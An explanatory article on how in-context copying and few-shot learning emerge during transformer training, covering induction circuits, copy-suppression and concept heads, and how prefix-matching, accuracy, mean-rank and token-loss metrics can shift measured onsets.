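# How in-context copying and few-shot ability emerge during transformer training

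## What are in-context copying and few-shot ability?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all current ones are transformers. A trained transformer uses both what training has stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the prompt, which is the text it has to continue. In-context copying and few-shot ability are two ways of using the prompt. Copying means predicting a word because it followed an earlier occurrence of the prompt's last word. Few-shot ability means solving a task from a handful of worked examples in the prompt. Both appear early in training, copying often quite suddenly. Since 2022, researchers have argued over how much few-shot ability depends on copying.

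Two prompts bring out the difference. One is a nonsense string:

```
vek dolm tri sashu obb vek dolm tri
```

The other is a set of film reviews with the last label missing:

```
A warm and very funny film → positive
Two hours I will never get back → negative
The songs alone are worth the ticket → positive
Badly lit and worse acted →
```

The training data doesn't show what comes after "tri", because nobody writes these words. The only useful evidence is that "sashu" followed the earlier "tri". A model can get the string right by finding that earlier occurrence and outputting whatever came next, regardless of what the words mean. The same rule can produce wrong predictions on ordinary prose. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested their models on the opening of the first Harry Potter book in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They found that once the models could copy, they became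 worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Literal copying does badly on the reviews too. The arrow has appeared three times, twice before "positive" and once before "negative", so a model that repeats what most often follows an arrow will answer "positive". To answer correctly, it has to recognize that the words after the arrows are labels, that they match the reviewer's opinion, and that "badly lit" is a complaint. It can only learn the last of these from training. Still, the correct answer, "negative", is in the prompt, and a model could in principle reach it by copying from the right line.

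### The working parts

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models in the Harry Potter test split "The Dursleys" into four tokens, the last of which is "leys". At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities. The model is trained to predict the next token. The training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The loss measures the model's error and equals −ln p, in units called nats, where p is the probability the model gave the true next token. The loss is 0.69 nats when p is one half and 4.6 nats when p is one in a hundred.

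Between the incoming token and the outgoing logits lies a stack of layers. Each position carries a running vector, a long list of numbers that starts out as a representation of the token itself and to which every layer adds something. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which layers communicate. In the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the vector after layer ℓ is

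h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + Σⱼ a(ℓ, j)

where m(ℓ) is the output of a small network that works on one position at a time and a(ℓ, j) is the output of the j-th attention head in that layer. Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each position up to the current one (its attention), blends information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the running vector at the current position.

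Copying needs this movement. A model without attention can use only the current token, so the best it can do, as Elhage and colleagues point out, is learn which token usually follows it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". That doesn't help with "tri". In ordinary transformers, a previous-token head and an induction head in different layers do the copying, and together they form an induction circuit.

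Researchers study how such parts develop by saving checkpoints, copies of the model at successive points in training, and running the same test on each. The spacing of the checkpoints limits what they can observe. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, saved one every 100 training steps. The public checkpoints of the OLMo models come every 1,000 steps. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, did not use them because the earliest had already been trained on 4 billion tokens, and copying had probably formed by then.

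The other basic tool is ablation, which means disabling part of a model to see how its behaviour changes. An experimenter might delete an attention head's output, or replace it with the head's average output over many prompts to remove information specific to the current prompt.

### Two meanings of "in-context learning"

Both opening prompts require in-context learning in the broad sense of using information in the prompt to predict better without changing the weights. Researchers have measured in-context learning in two different ways.

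In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) brought the term "in-context learning" into wide use with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (individual weights). They gave the model an instruction, demonstrations of a task, or both, and counted how often it completed a new instance correctly. The few-shot case typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations. In-context learning in this sense is success on a task. They left open whether the model learns the task from the examples or recognises one from its training, and noted in a footnote that their terms were meant to cover both.

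Olsson and colleagues, following earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues, instead used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts tokens better later in a document, where it has more context. They measured this as the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th, averaged over many documents. The measure does not depend on a choice of tasks, but they acknowledged that it does not isolate any particular behaviour. A repeated surname, a settled topic and a worked example can all lower the later loss.

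The two measures behave differently as models grow. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, the drop in loss rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, then stayed near that level in small and large models alike. In the GPT-3 family, few-shot accuracy rose with model size, and faster than accuracy without examples. The drop in loss may stay flat partly because it is a difference, and the loss at the 50th token also keeps falling during training. But a model can still improve on one measure without improving on the other.

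This matters because the claim that set off much of the debate was a claim about the loss measure. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. Many readers took that to be about few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, then ablated heads in twelve models and appeared to find the opposite. Few-shot accuracy depended mostly on a different group, the function-vector heads, whose output carries a summary of the task that the examples demonstrate. When they scored the ablated models by the drop in loss instead, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, though the gap narrowed with size. Much of the contradiction, they concluded, came from two quantities sharing one name, and they proposed calling the loss measure the token-loss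 difference. (They also blamed an overlap in behaviour between the two kinds of head, and the small size of the models in earlier work.)

The token-loss difference follows copying so closely partly because copying can predict many of the tokens in ordinary text. In Şahin and colleagues' training data, a model could find the right token at 31.7% of positions by matching the preceding token to an earlier occurrence and copying what came next. An average over all positions will therefore change considerably when a model learns to copy, whether or not it also gets better at tasks.

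Some researchers still defend the wide meaning of in-context learning. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, include any case in which context lowers the loss on later predictions. They see few-shot learning as one fairly narrow case, in which the useful context is a series of parallel input-output pairs. Another case is working out what "it" refers to in a sentence. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, likewise focus on the fall in loss with context, and argue that it follows predictably from next-token training. Both the wide and narrow usages are fine, but it is a mistake to treat evidence about the loss as evidence about tasks. Recent work is more careful about this. For example, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports few-shot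 performance and the token-loss score as separate curves.

### Is the answer in the prompt, and is it in the weights?

Few-shot tasks differ in how much copying could help. Todd and colleagues call a task extractive if the model only has to retrieve the answer from the prompt, and abstractive if it has to produce an answer the prompt does not contain. Şahin and colleagues give "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:" as an example of an extractive task, where the answer is "pen", the first item in the second list. Their abstractive example is "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt". Copying cannot produce the answer, "Cairo", because it appears nowhere in the prompt.

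Classification falls between the two. Todd and colleagues count film-review sentiment as an abstractive task, and no review contains its own label. But with only two labels, a handful of examples will nearly always include the correct one, so a model that copies a label from the examples will be right some of the time even if it can't tell a positive review from a negative one. Şahin and colleagues therefore also run a target-excluded evaluation, in which no example in the prompt has the correct answer as its label.

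A separate distinction is where the link between input and answer is stored. In-weights learning stores it in the weights during training, so the model can use it even when the prompt doesn't contain it, as when it predicts "Obama" after "Barack". Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, devised clean tests of in-weights and in-context learning. They trained a transformer on sequences of handwritten characters, each followed by a numerical label, and kept each character's label the same throughout training.

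To test in-context learning, the researchers showed the trained model four examples each of two characters it had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random for that sequence alone. They then asked it to label one more example of one of these characters. The model could not have learned these labels in training, so any accuracy above 50% (scoring only the two labels) has to come from the prompt. To test in-weights learning, they asked for the usual label of a familiar character that did not appear among the examples. The prompt doesn't help with this, and chance accuracy is about 1 in 1,600.

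In ordinary language tasks, the separation is rarely so clean. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses an idealised model in which a gate chooses between an in-context predictor and an in-weight one, but classifying the film reviews uses both kinds of learning at once. The examples show that "positive" and "negative" are the permitted answers. The model had already learned what counts as praise during training, and very likely also that reviews go with such labels. We therefore can't tell from a correct answer how much the examples and the weights each contributed.

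### Why the timing is hard to interpret

Copying and few-shot ability appear at about the same point in training. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form, and the token-loss difference jump, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the Pythia models, a public family with many saved checkpoints, Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads emerging at around step 1,000 of 143,000, which is about 2 billion tokens. Few-shot accuracy began to climb at about the same time and kept climbing until the end of training, long after the induction heads had levelled off.

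Few-shot ability may build on copying. Olsson and colleagues gave a model with 13 billion parameters a prompt made of lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. One attention head, which also copied random strings, placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. Copying the label from a similar line, when no line is identical, is a simple kind of classification. Olsson and colleagues offered this as an anecdote showing what such heads can do, and it does not establish that models usually classify this way.

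The two abilities could also have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility as an objection to their own hypothesis. The sudden change might be the point at which a model learns to combine heads in different layers, which would make copying and several other mechanisms possible at once. The common cause could also be the training data. Natural text contains many repeated phrases, which make copying useful for prediction, and many parallel constructions, which Lampinen and colleagues see as a likely source of few-shot learning. A model trained on such text might acquire both abilities early without either depending on the other.

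The tests may also overlap. If the correct label is in the prompt, a model that has just learned to copy will score better on a few-shot test, so its copying and few-shot scores will rise together even if nothing else about the model has changed.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that ablating a head in a finished model can show that the head is necessary at that checkpoint, but not whether its formation caused the ability to develop. A head could have helped the ability develop even if the mature model no longer uses it, or it could have taken over the job from something else late in training. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to change the training and see which abilities still develop. The answer may also vary with the task. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) separates copying from combining pieces of information in the prompt, and concludes that models acquire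 in-context learning as several capabilities that develop on different schedules.

Most experiments of this kind use small transformers, because training a large model many times is too expensive. The smallest are toy models with two layers, such as the attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed by hand and the 50-million-parameter language models of Aoyama and colleagues. Language models of about a billion parameters, the size of the main models that Şahin and colleagues trained from scratch, still count as small. Şahin and colleagues repeated their comparison at 2.8 billion parameters, and *From Copying to Composition* used models of up to 8 billion. These larger models, and much larger ones such as GPT-3, serve as comparisons, and results can differ with model size. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and function-vector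 heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. Function-vector heads had a clear advantage only in larger models.

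## How does an induction circuit copy?

Take the sequence "a b c a b", where each letter stands for one token. The earlier "b" came just before "c", so copying predicts "c" again. An induction circuit makes this prediction with two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, and adds a record of that token to the running vector:

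| Position | Token | Record from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none |
| 2 | b | after a |
| 3 | c | **after b** |
| 4 | a | after c |
| 5 | b | after a |

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 5 it compares the current token, "b", with the records at every position so far. Only position 3 holds "after b", so most of the head's attention goes there. The head then reads the token at that position, "c", and raises its logit.

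The same thing happened one step earlier. At position 4 the current token was "a", the matching record was at position 2, and the head raised the logit of "b", which did come next. The procedure does not depend on which tokens are involved, so it works equally well on "vek dolm tri".

### Where to look and what to write

An attention head has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. Elhage and colleagues showed that the head's behaviour is easier to understand if we multiply the matrices in pairs. The query-key product, W_QK, determines where the head attends. The output-value product, W_OV, determines what it writes once it attends there.

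Let x(i) be the running vector at position i when it reaches the head. Leaving out a scaling constant, the head at position i scores each position j up to i, and turns the scores into attention weights:

score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ · W_QK · x(j)

A(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k)), with k running from 1 to i

The weights add up to 1, and a position with a modestly higher score gets much more attention. If position 3 scores 5 in our example and the other four positions score 0, the weight on position 3 is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4), or about 0.97. When there was no match, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attended to a special token at the start of the text and had little effect.

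The head's direct effect on the logits at position i is

Σⱼ A(i, j) · W_U · W_OV · x(j)

where W_U is the matrix that turns a running vector into logits. (This ignores a normalization step. The effect is "direct" because later layers can also read the head's output and change the logits further.) A head copies if W_U · W_OV turns the vector for "c" into a higher logit for "c", and does the same for other tokens.

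The two products use different information from the same position. Whether the induction head attends to position 3 depends only on the record "after b", and what it writes depends only on the token there, "c". Both pieces of information fit into one running vector because each head reads and writes only a small part of it, typically between a tenth and a hundredth of its dimensions.

### How the induction head reads the record

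Write e(b) for the vector that represents the token "b" on entering the model. After the previous-token head has acted, the vector at position 3 is roughly

x(3) = e(c) + W_OV(prev) · e(b)

The second term is the record "after b". At position 5 the vector still contains e(b), because "b" is the token there. If we put both vectors into the induction head's score, one of the resulting terms is

e(b)ᵀ · W_QK(ind) · W_OV(prev) · e(b)

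This term links the two heads. The product of matrices in the middle compares the current token with the token before some earlier position. The circuit works only if training makes the result large when those two tokens are the same and small when they differ. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head changes the keys of another.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" checks this explanation against the weights of a two-layer, attention-only model. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a full table of how each token affects every other would have about 2.5 billion entries, so the paper summarises each matrix by its eigenvalues. Mostly positive eigenvalues suggest that a matrix maps tokens to themselves, which both matching and copying require. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both. The paper acknowledges that this isn't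 proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it should raise. A behavioural test supports the same conclusion. When a random string of tokens appeared three times in a row, the heads attended to the right places in the repeats, although such strings are nothing like the training text.

Real circuits can be more complicated than the one in the table. The original diagram of this model showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads, but that result came from a software bug. A later, corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, which could let them match on more than one token of context.

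Olsson and colleagues also found signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, a model that adds information about position to the running vector. In this mechanism, an earlier head at the final "b" attends to the previous "b" and copies its position, 2. The induction head shifts that number forward by one and attends to position 3. The prediction is the same, but the earlier head changes the induction head's query instead of its key.

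### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, every head reads the vectors as they enter the model, so the vector at position 3 represents "c" and perhaps its position, but not the "b" before it. Like our sequence, "b a c a b" has "c" at position 3 and "b" at position 5, but here copying should predict "a". A head must therefore give position 3 the same score in both sequences, although "c" is the right answer only in ours.

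One-layer models do copy, but more crudely. In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads by the eigenvalue measure. Such a head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on patterns in the training data, and raises their logits. It can repeat a name where a name would fit, but it can't find what followed the current token last time. It also makes odd mistakes because where it attends and what it writes are determined separately. For example, a head that uses an earlier "keep" to promote both "in mind" and "at bay" must also promote "in bay" and "at mind".

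Olsson and colleagues tested this account by changing the architecture so that each head could mix the key at every position with the key from the position before, in a learned proportion. A one-layer model with this change went through the abrupt rise in token-loss difference that ordinary one-layer models never show, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that lack of access to the previous token was the obstacle in small models.

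The one known exception is that a one-layer model could gather nearly the whole prompt into the final position and have the small network there compute what followed "b". But Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved in 2024 that a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be.

### Attending to the right token without copying it

Tracing weights is hard in large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must do two things:

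- **Prefix matching:** it attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- **Copying:** its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The random tokens rule out the cruder kind of copying, which relies on knowing which tokens plausibly follow which.

W_QK determines how well a head matches prefixes and W_OV determines how well it copies. Training can set them independently, so a head can score high on one and low on the other. In the 13-billion-parameter model of Olsson and colleagues, one head scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. During translation, it attended to the matching word in the other language but did not always raise the logit of the correct translation. They guessed that later layers had to process its output further. In their models with more than 16 layers, they also found a few heads that matched prefixes well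 but had negative copying scores. These heads attended to the token that copying would predict and made it less likely, which Olsson and colleagues did not explain.

The following year, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) offered an explanation based on one head in the smallest version of GPT-2. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except this suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text.

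On "a b c a b", a copy-suppression head would attend to position 3, as an induction head does, but it would do so because an induction head in an earlier layer has already made "c" the likely next token. The suppression head attends to earlier appearances of whatever token the model is about to predict, and may never use the record at position 3 that "b" came before "c". A high prefix-matching score therefore doesn't show that a head copies, or even takes part in an induction circuit. The GPT-2 head ranked first in the model both for suppressing copies in ordinary sentences and for doing the opposite of induction on random tokens.

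McDougall and colleagues did not establish why such heads form. They may form to correct overconfidence. Removing this head's direct effect moved the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

Because of suppression, an ablation experiment can also make a copying head look less important than it is. When an experimenter disables the head, the suppression heads have less to suppress, and their weaker output makes up for some of the loss. McDougall and colleagues measured this on sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and Mary then hands something over. The text stops just before the recipient's name, and the model should answer "John". They disabled the three main heads that copy the name and found that two suppression heads supplied 39% of the compensation by later heads.

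### Heads that copy words and meanings

Induction heads copy one token at a time, which makes them poorly suited to translation. The French "pommes de terre" and the English "potatoes" split into different numbers of tokens, and those tokens may not match. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) found that models have separate heads that copy whole words, called concept induction heads.

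To identify concept heads, researchers used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output from a prompt in which the word had already appeared and inserted it into a run on a prompt where it had not, at the position just before the word begins. They then measured the probability of the word's second token, "ax". A head that carries the whole word should raise this probability, while one that carries only the next token should have little effect on it. When the next word is "windowpane", token-level induction heads attend to its first token and concept heads to its last, where models tend to gather the meaning of a word.

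Ablation provides the best evidence that the two sets of heads are separate. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b lists of ten words, each followed by a partly completed list that either repeated the words or gave their translations, synonyms or antonyms. Disabling the concept heads made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but left literal copying intact. Disabling the token-level heads left the model unable to copy nonsense strings but largely preserved translation. The model could still copy lists of English words after either ablation, presumably because either set of heads can copy them.

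Disabling 32 token-level heads made models paraphrase passages they were asked to copy. Llama-3-8b, for example, turned a four-line Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression. Results were similar in OLMo-2-7b but less clear in Pythia-6.9b. The division between head types isn't absolute, since one of the strongest token-level heads in Llama-2-7b also attended to the ends of words.

The concept heads seem to carry information that is independent of language. Feucht and colleagues took the heads' outputs while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child".

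### Heads that match abstract roles

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task that depends even less on particular tokens. Each example follows one of two patterns, ABA or ABB, and the model has to complete the last one:

```
vek dolm vek
tri obb tri
sashu lup
```

The answer is "sashu". The examples share no words, so copying whatever came next in an earlier example gives the wrong word. Llama3-70B solved 95% of such problems after two examples.

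Yang and colleagues traced this to three groups of heads. Heads in early layers mark each token by its role, so that "vek" and "tri" both count as A. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the sequence of roles in the examples to predict which role comes next. Heads in later layers then find the token with that role in the current example and raise its logit. Disabling the top-scoring heads in any of the three groups quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero. Disabling low-scoring heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost all the model's heads were disabled.

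Across the model's heads, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score, which identifies ordinary induction heads, and 0.82 with the score that identifies function-vector heads. These results suggest that symbolic induction heads are mostly distinct from ordinary induction heads and largely the same as function-vector heads. The evidence comes from one model and two simple patterns, and the heads' outputs still contained some information about the particular tokens.

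Olsson and colleagues reported single heads that both copied random strings and handled translation or categories. The later findings don't contradict this, because a few heads can do both even if different heads have the largest effect on each task. Olsson and colleagues picked out heads that passed the random-token test and looked at what else they did, whereas Feucht and colleagues and Yang and colleagues ranked all heads by their effect on a given task.

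### Which of these heads can classify?

The film reviews in the previous section end with "Badly lit and worse acted →", and literal copying gives the wrong label. A strict induction head makes this mistake because all three earlier labels are marked the same way, as coming after "→", so it can repeat a label but can't select one based on the review's content. Copy-suppression heads can't do this either, since they only make a predicted token less likely.

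A small change to what the heads match would let them classify. If earlier layers had marked both the second label and the final arrow as following a complaint, the head would attend mostly to "negative" and copy it. Olsson and colleagues proposed that some induction heads in large models work like this, matching abstract features instead of exact tokens. The closest example is their head that sorted pairs such as "June grape" by category, which scored 0.94 for prefix matching and 0.69 for copying, but they could not trace its mechanism in the weights. Even such a head can only classify when the right label is already in the prompt, so it would fail a target-excluded evaluation.

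Concept heads can help to produce answers that the prompt does not contain, such as the translation of a word. But to classify "badly lit", a model must both carry the phrase's meaning to the final arrow and turn that meaning into a label. Feucht and colleagues' main experiments covered copying, translation, synonyms and antonyms, not labelled examples. Symbolic induction heads use examples to settle which of two patterns applies, which is closer to what classification requires. In Yang and colleagues' task, however, the answer was always a word from the unfinished example, and the model did not have to connect a word's meaning with a label.

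## How are copying and few-shot ability measured during training?

Researchers find out when an ability appears by running the same test, or probe, on every checkpoint. The onset is the stretch of training in which the result first rises clearly above its starting level. Copying probes measure either single attention heads or the model's predictions, while few-shot probes measure only predictions. Few-shot results are harder to interpret because a model can reach the right label in several ways.

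### Scoring attention heads

The prefix-matching score measures how much attention a head pays to the token that copying would predict. The test text is a sequence of n random tokens followed by the same sequence again. If A(i, j) is the attention that the head pays from position i to position j, then Aoyama and colleagues compute

score = (1/n) · Σᵢ A(i, i − n + 1), with i running from n + 1 to 2n

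For "a b c a b c", n is 3 and the sum covers positions 4 to 6. Suppose a head attends like this:

| Position | Token | What followed it last time | Attention paid there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b, at position 2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | b | c, at position 3 | 0.8 |
| 6 | c | a, at position 4 | 0.4 |

The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.7. Şahin and colleagues leave off the last token, so they would score the same head (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. This omission hardly matters with the usual 50 tokens, but other methods differ more. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) repeat each 50-token sequence four times and leave out the most and least frequent 4% of the vocabulary. Scores from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

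The chance score falls as the text gets longer. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6 of it to the right tokens in the example, for a score of 0.21. With 50 tokens, the score drops to about 0.014. But researchers usually plot the best head in the model, and the best of many heads will beat the average by luck. In Şahin and colleagues' model with a billion parameters, the best of 128 heads scored 0.076 before any training. Chance scores can be much higher in very short contexts. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that a head needs a score of 0.72 to stand out from chance (at the 1% level) when the context is four tokens long, and 0.16 when it is 16. Some of their short-context models had quite high scores without having learned anything about copying.

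A head can also attend to the right token without copying it, as copy-suppression heads do, so researchers usually measure the head's contribution to the logits as well. They multiply the head's output by the matrices that turn it into logits, subtract the average, keep only the increases, and compare the correct token's increase with those of the other tokens in the sequence. If a head raises all 50 tokens in a sequence equally, the correct one gets about a fiftieth of the total increase. This measure covers only the head's direct effect on the logits, so it underrates heads that act through later layers.

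Researchers disagree about whether the second test is necessary. Aoyama and colleagues found the two scores so strongly correlated that they mostly report the attention score. Doan and colleagues use attention alone, arguing that nearly all heads copy to some extent, so a copying score doesn't distinguish induction heads. But in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 1,024 heads, the two tests mostly pick out different heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) selects the top 5% of heads on each test, about 51 heads, and only seven are in both groups. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which looks for the training examples that promote induction heads, gets worse results with an attention-only score than with a probe of the whole head. Attention alone seems good enough to date the onset in a small model, but not to count the induction heads in a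 large one.

A low prefix-matching score doesn't rule out copying. Şahin and colleagues tried to prevent copying by penalizing the attention pattern this score measures in the training loss. The scores fell, but the model still learned to repeat random tokens. Its heads attended one position past the token to be copied, where they could still read which token it was, probably because a previous-token head had stored that token's identity there.

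A high score on both tests shows what a head can do, but the model may not depend on that ability. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short random sequences, each followed by a copy of itself, into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. This raised induction scores but did not reliably improve few-shot accuracy. When they disabled the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, few-shot accuracy fell by the largest proportion in the models trained only on natural text.

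### Scoring predictions on repeated text

The most direct test of copying is whether the model predicts the second copy of a random sequence. Accuracy is the share of tokens in the second copy that the model ranks first:

accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ [1 if the top prediction for position i is correct, otherwise 0]

Mean rank is the average position of the correct token in the model's ranking of its vocabulary, where 1 is best. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.002% and a mean rank of about 25,000. A model that has only learned to pick tokens at random from a 50-token prompt would get 2% right.

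Both formulas include the first token of the second copy, which no model could predict because nothing has repeated yet. A model that copies perfectly therefore gets 49 out of 50 tokens right, an accuracy of 98%, but if it ranks that first token 25,000th, its mean rank is about 500. Mean rank detects small early improvements well, but a few very bad guesses can dominate it.

Neither measure identifies the mechanism, because both test the whole model and any circuit could be producing the right answer. Random strings are also unlike ordinary text, so a model may treat them differently. In another attempt to prevent copying, Şahin and colleagues penalised the attention pattern only on random sequences. The model adapted to those sequences and kept copying natural text as before.

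They therefore also test 25-token passages from Wikipedia, each repeated up to the last token, which the model has to supply. This probe has no fixed chance level, because a good language model can often guess the last word without having seen it. As a control, the model is shown the unfinished passage only once. In a model that Şahin and colleagues trained without rewarding copying, accuracy on repeated passages rose at first, but accuracy on unrepeated passages started at about the level that this rise reached. The early rise therefore came from better prediction of English, not from copying. The gap in accuracy between repeated and unrepeated passages is a better measure of copying than accuracy on repeated passages alone.

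### How a metric can move an onset

Aoyama and colleagues plotted four of these measures for a model with 125 million parameters, trained on batches of 16 sequences of 128 tokens. The best prefix-matching score, the best logit contribution, accuracy and mean rank all changed abruptly at around the same time, but accuracy rose slightly later than the others. Accuracy counts only first-place predictions, so it doesn't change if the correct token climbs from last place to second.

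Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose the correct token's rank improves like this over six checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of correct token | 20,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The model improves at every step, but a plot of accuracy alone would show no progress until a sudden jump at the last checkpoint. Accuracy can make an onset look later and sharper than it is. This doesn't fully explain the abrupt change in the 125-million-parameter model, because attention and mean rank also changed abruptly.

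Accuracy can completely hide the onset of copying. Aoyama and colleagues trained one model on batches of 512 sequences, and its accuracy on repeated tokens suggested that it never learned to copy during the billion tokens of training. But its mean rank improved abruptly, as in the other models.

The measured onset also depends on how it is defined. Suppose a head's score stays at 0.02 until step 1,000, climbs to 0.82 by step 2,000, and then levels off. Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight lines to such a curve and take the point where the first two meet, which is step 1,000. Earlier studies used the point where the score crosses a threshold or where the curve is steepest. A threshold of 0.5 would put the onset at about step 1,600 if the climb is steady, and the steepest point of an S-shaped climb would be near step 1,500. Because these definitions can give onsets hundreds of steps apart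 for the same curve, it is only safe to compare the onsets of two abilities if both were dated in the same way.

### Token-loss difference

With L(t) as the average loss on the t-th token of a document,

token-loss difference = L(50) − L(500)

Olsson and colleagues originally subtracted in the opposite order, so their scores are negative. The score is zero if the text between tokens 50 and 500 doesn't help the model. The choice of these two positions was somewhat arbitrary, but they got similar results when they compared other positions with the last token of an 8,192-token context.

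The token-loss difference leaves out anything that lowers the loss equally at both positions. Large models predict better than small ones throughout a document, and Olsson and colleagues found that most of this advantage appears within the first ten tokens. If a large model's loss falls from 3.0 nats at the earlier position to 2.6 at the later one, and a small model's falls from 4.0 to 3.6, both have a difference of 0.4 nats, even if the opening words improve the large model's predictions much more.

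The score can also go up when a model gets worse. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that disabling most heads other than induction heads increased it. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context. When the general knowledge is damaged, the context can improve predictions more, and most of that context is available only late in the document. Because models can copy many of the tokens in ordinary text, Şahin and colleagues also recompute the measure on positions where copying cannot help.

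### Why a correct label is ambiguous

Few-shot accuracy is the share of test prompts that the model completes correctly after a fixed number of worked examples. Yin and Steinhardt used ten examples per prompt and 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks, while Şahin and colleagues used five examples. Chance accuracy depends on the scoring method. If the experimenter compares only the probabilities of two labels, guessing gives 50%. If the model can output anything, an untrained model scores about zero, and one that has learned only to answer with some label from the prompt scores about 50%. A reader could easily mistake that rise during training for the model learning to classify.

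Here are the film reviews from the first section again, with a fourth example:

```
A warm and very funny film → positive
Two hours I will never get back → negative
The songs alone are worth the ticket → positive
I laughed all the way home → positive
Badly lit and worse acted →
```

A model could repeat the last label or the most common one, both of which are "positive". It could copy "negative" from the most similar earlier line, which is the other complaint. It could answer "negative" because of a learned prior, which is an expectation from training about which tasks, labels and input-label pairings are likely. Or it could work out from the examples that praise gets one label and complaints get the other.

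If the model answers "negative", it isn't just repeating the last or most common label, but the other three strategies all remain possible. If the last review were praise, all five would give the right answer. Experimenters separate the strategies by changing the examples:

| Strategy | Ordinary labels | Flipped labels | Symbols (@ for positive, # for negative) | Correct label excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
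| Repeat the last label | positive | negative | @ | positive |
| Repeat the most common label | positive | negative | @ | positive |
| Copy from the most similar line | negative | positive | # | positive |
| Follow the learned prior | negative | negative | no answer | negative |
| Learn the mapping from the examples | negative | positive | # | no answer |

In the last column, another favourable review labelled "positive" replaces the complaint in the second line.

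A model that copies from a similar line gives the same answers as one that learns the mapping in every column where both labels appear. Changing the labels can therefore show that a model uses the pairings in the prompt, but not whether it learned the mapping or copied from a similar line.

### What each control isolates

The simplest control is a zero-shot baseline, in which the model gets the same question without examples. Any improvement over it must come from the examples, but they may only have shown the model which words to answer with. Şahin and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing one example with five, since even one example shows the format. Accuracy rose on most tasks when the model got five examples instead of one.

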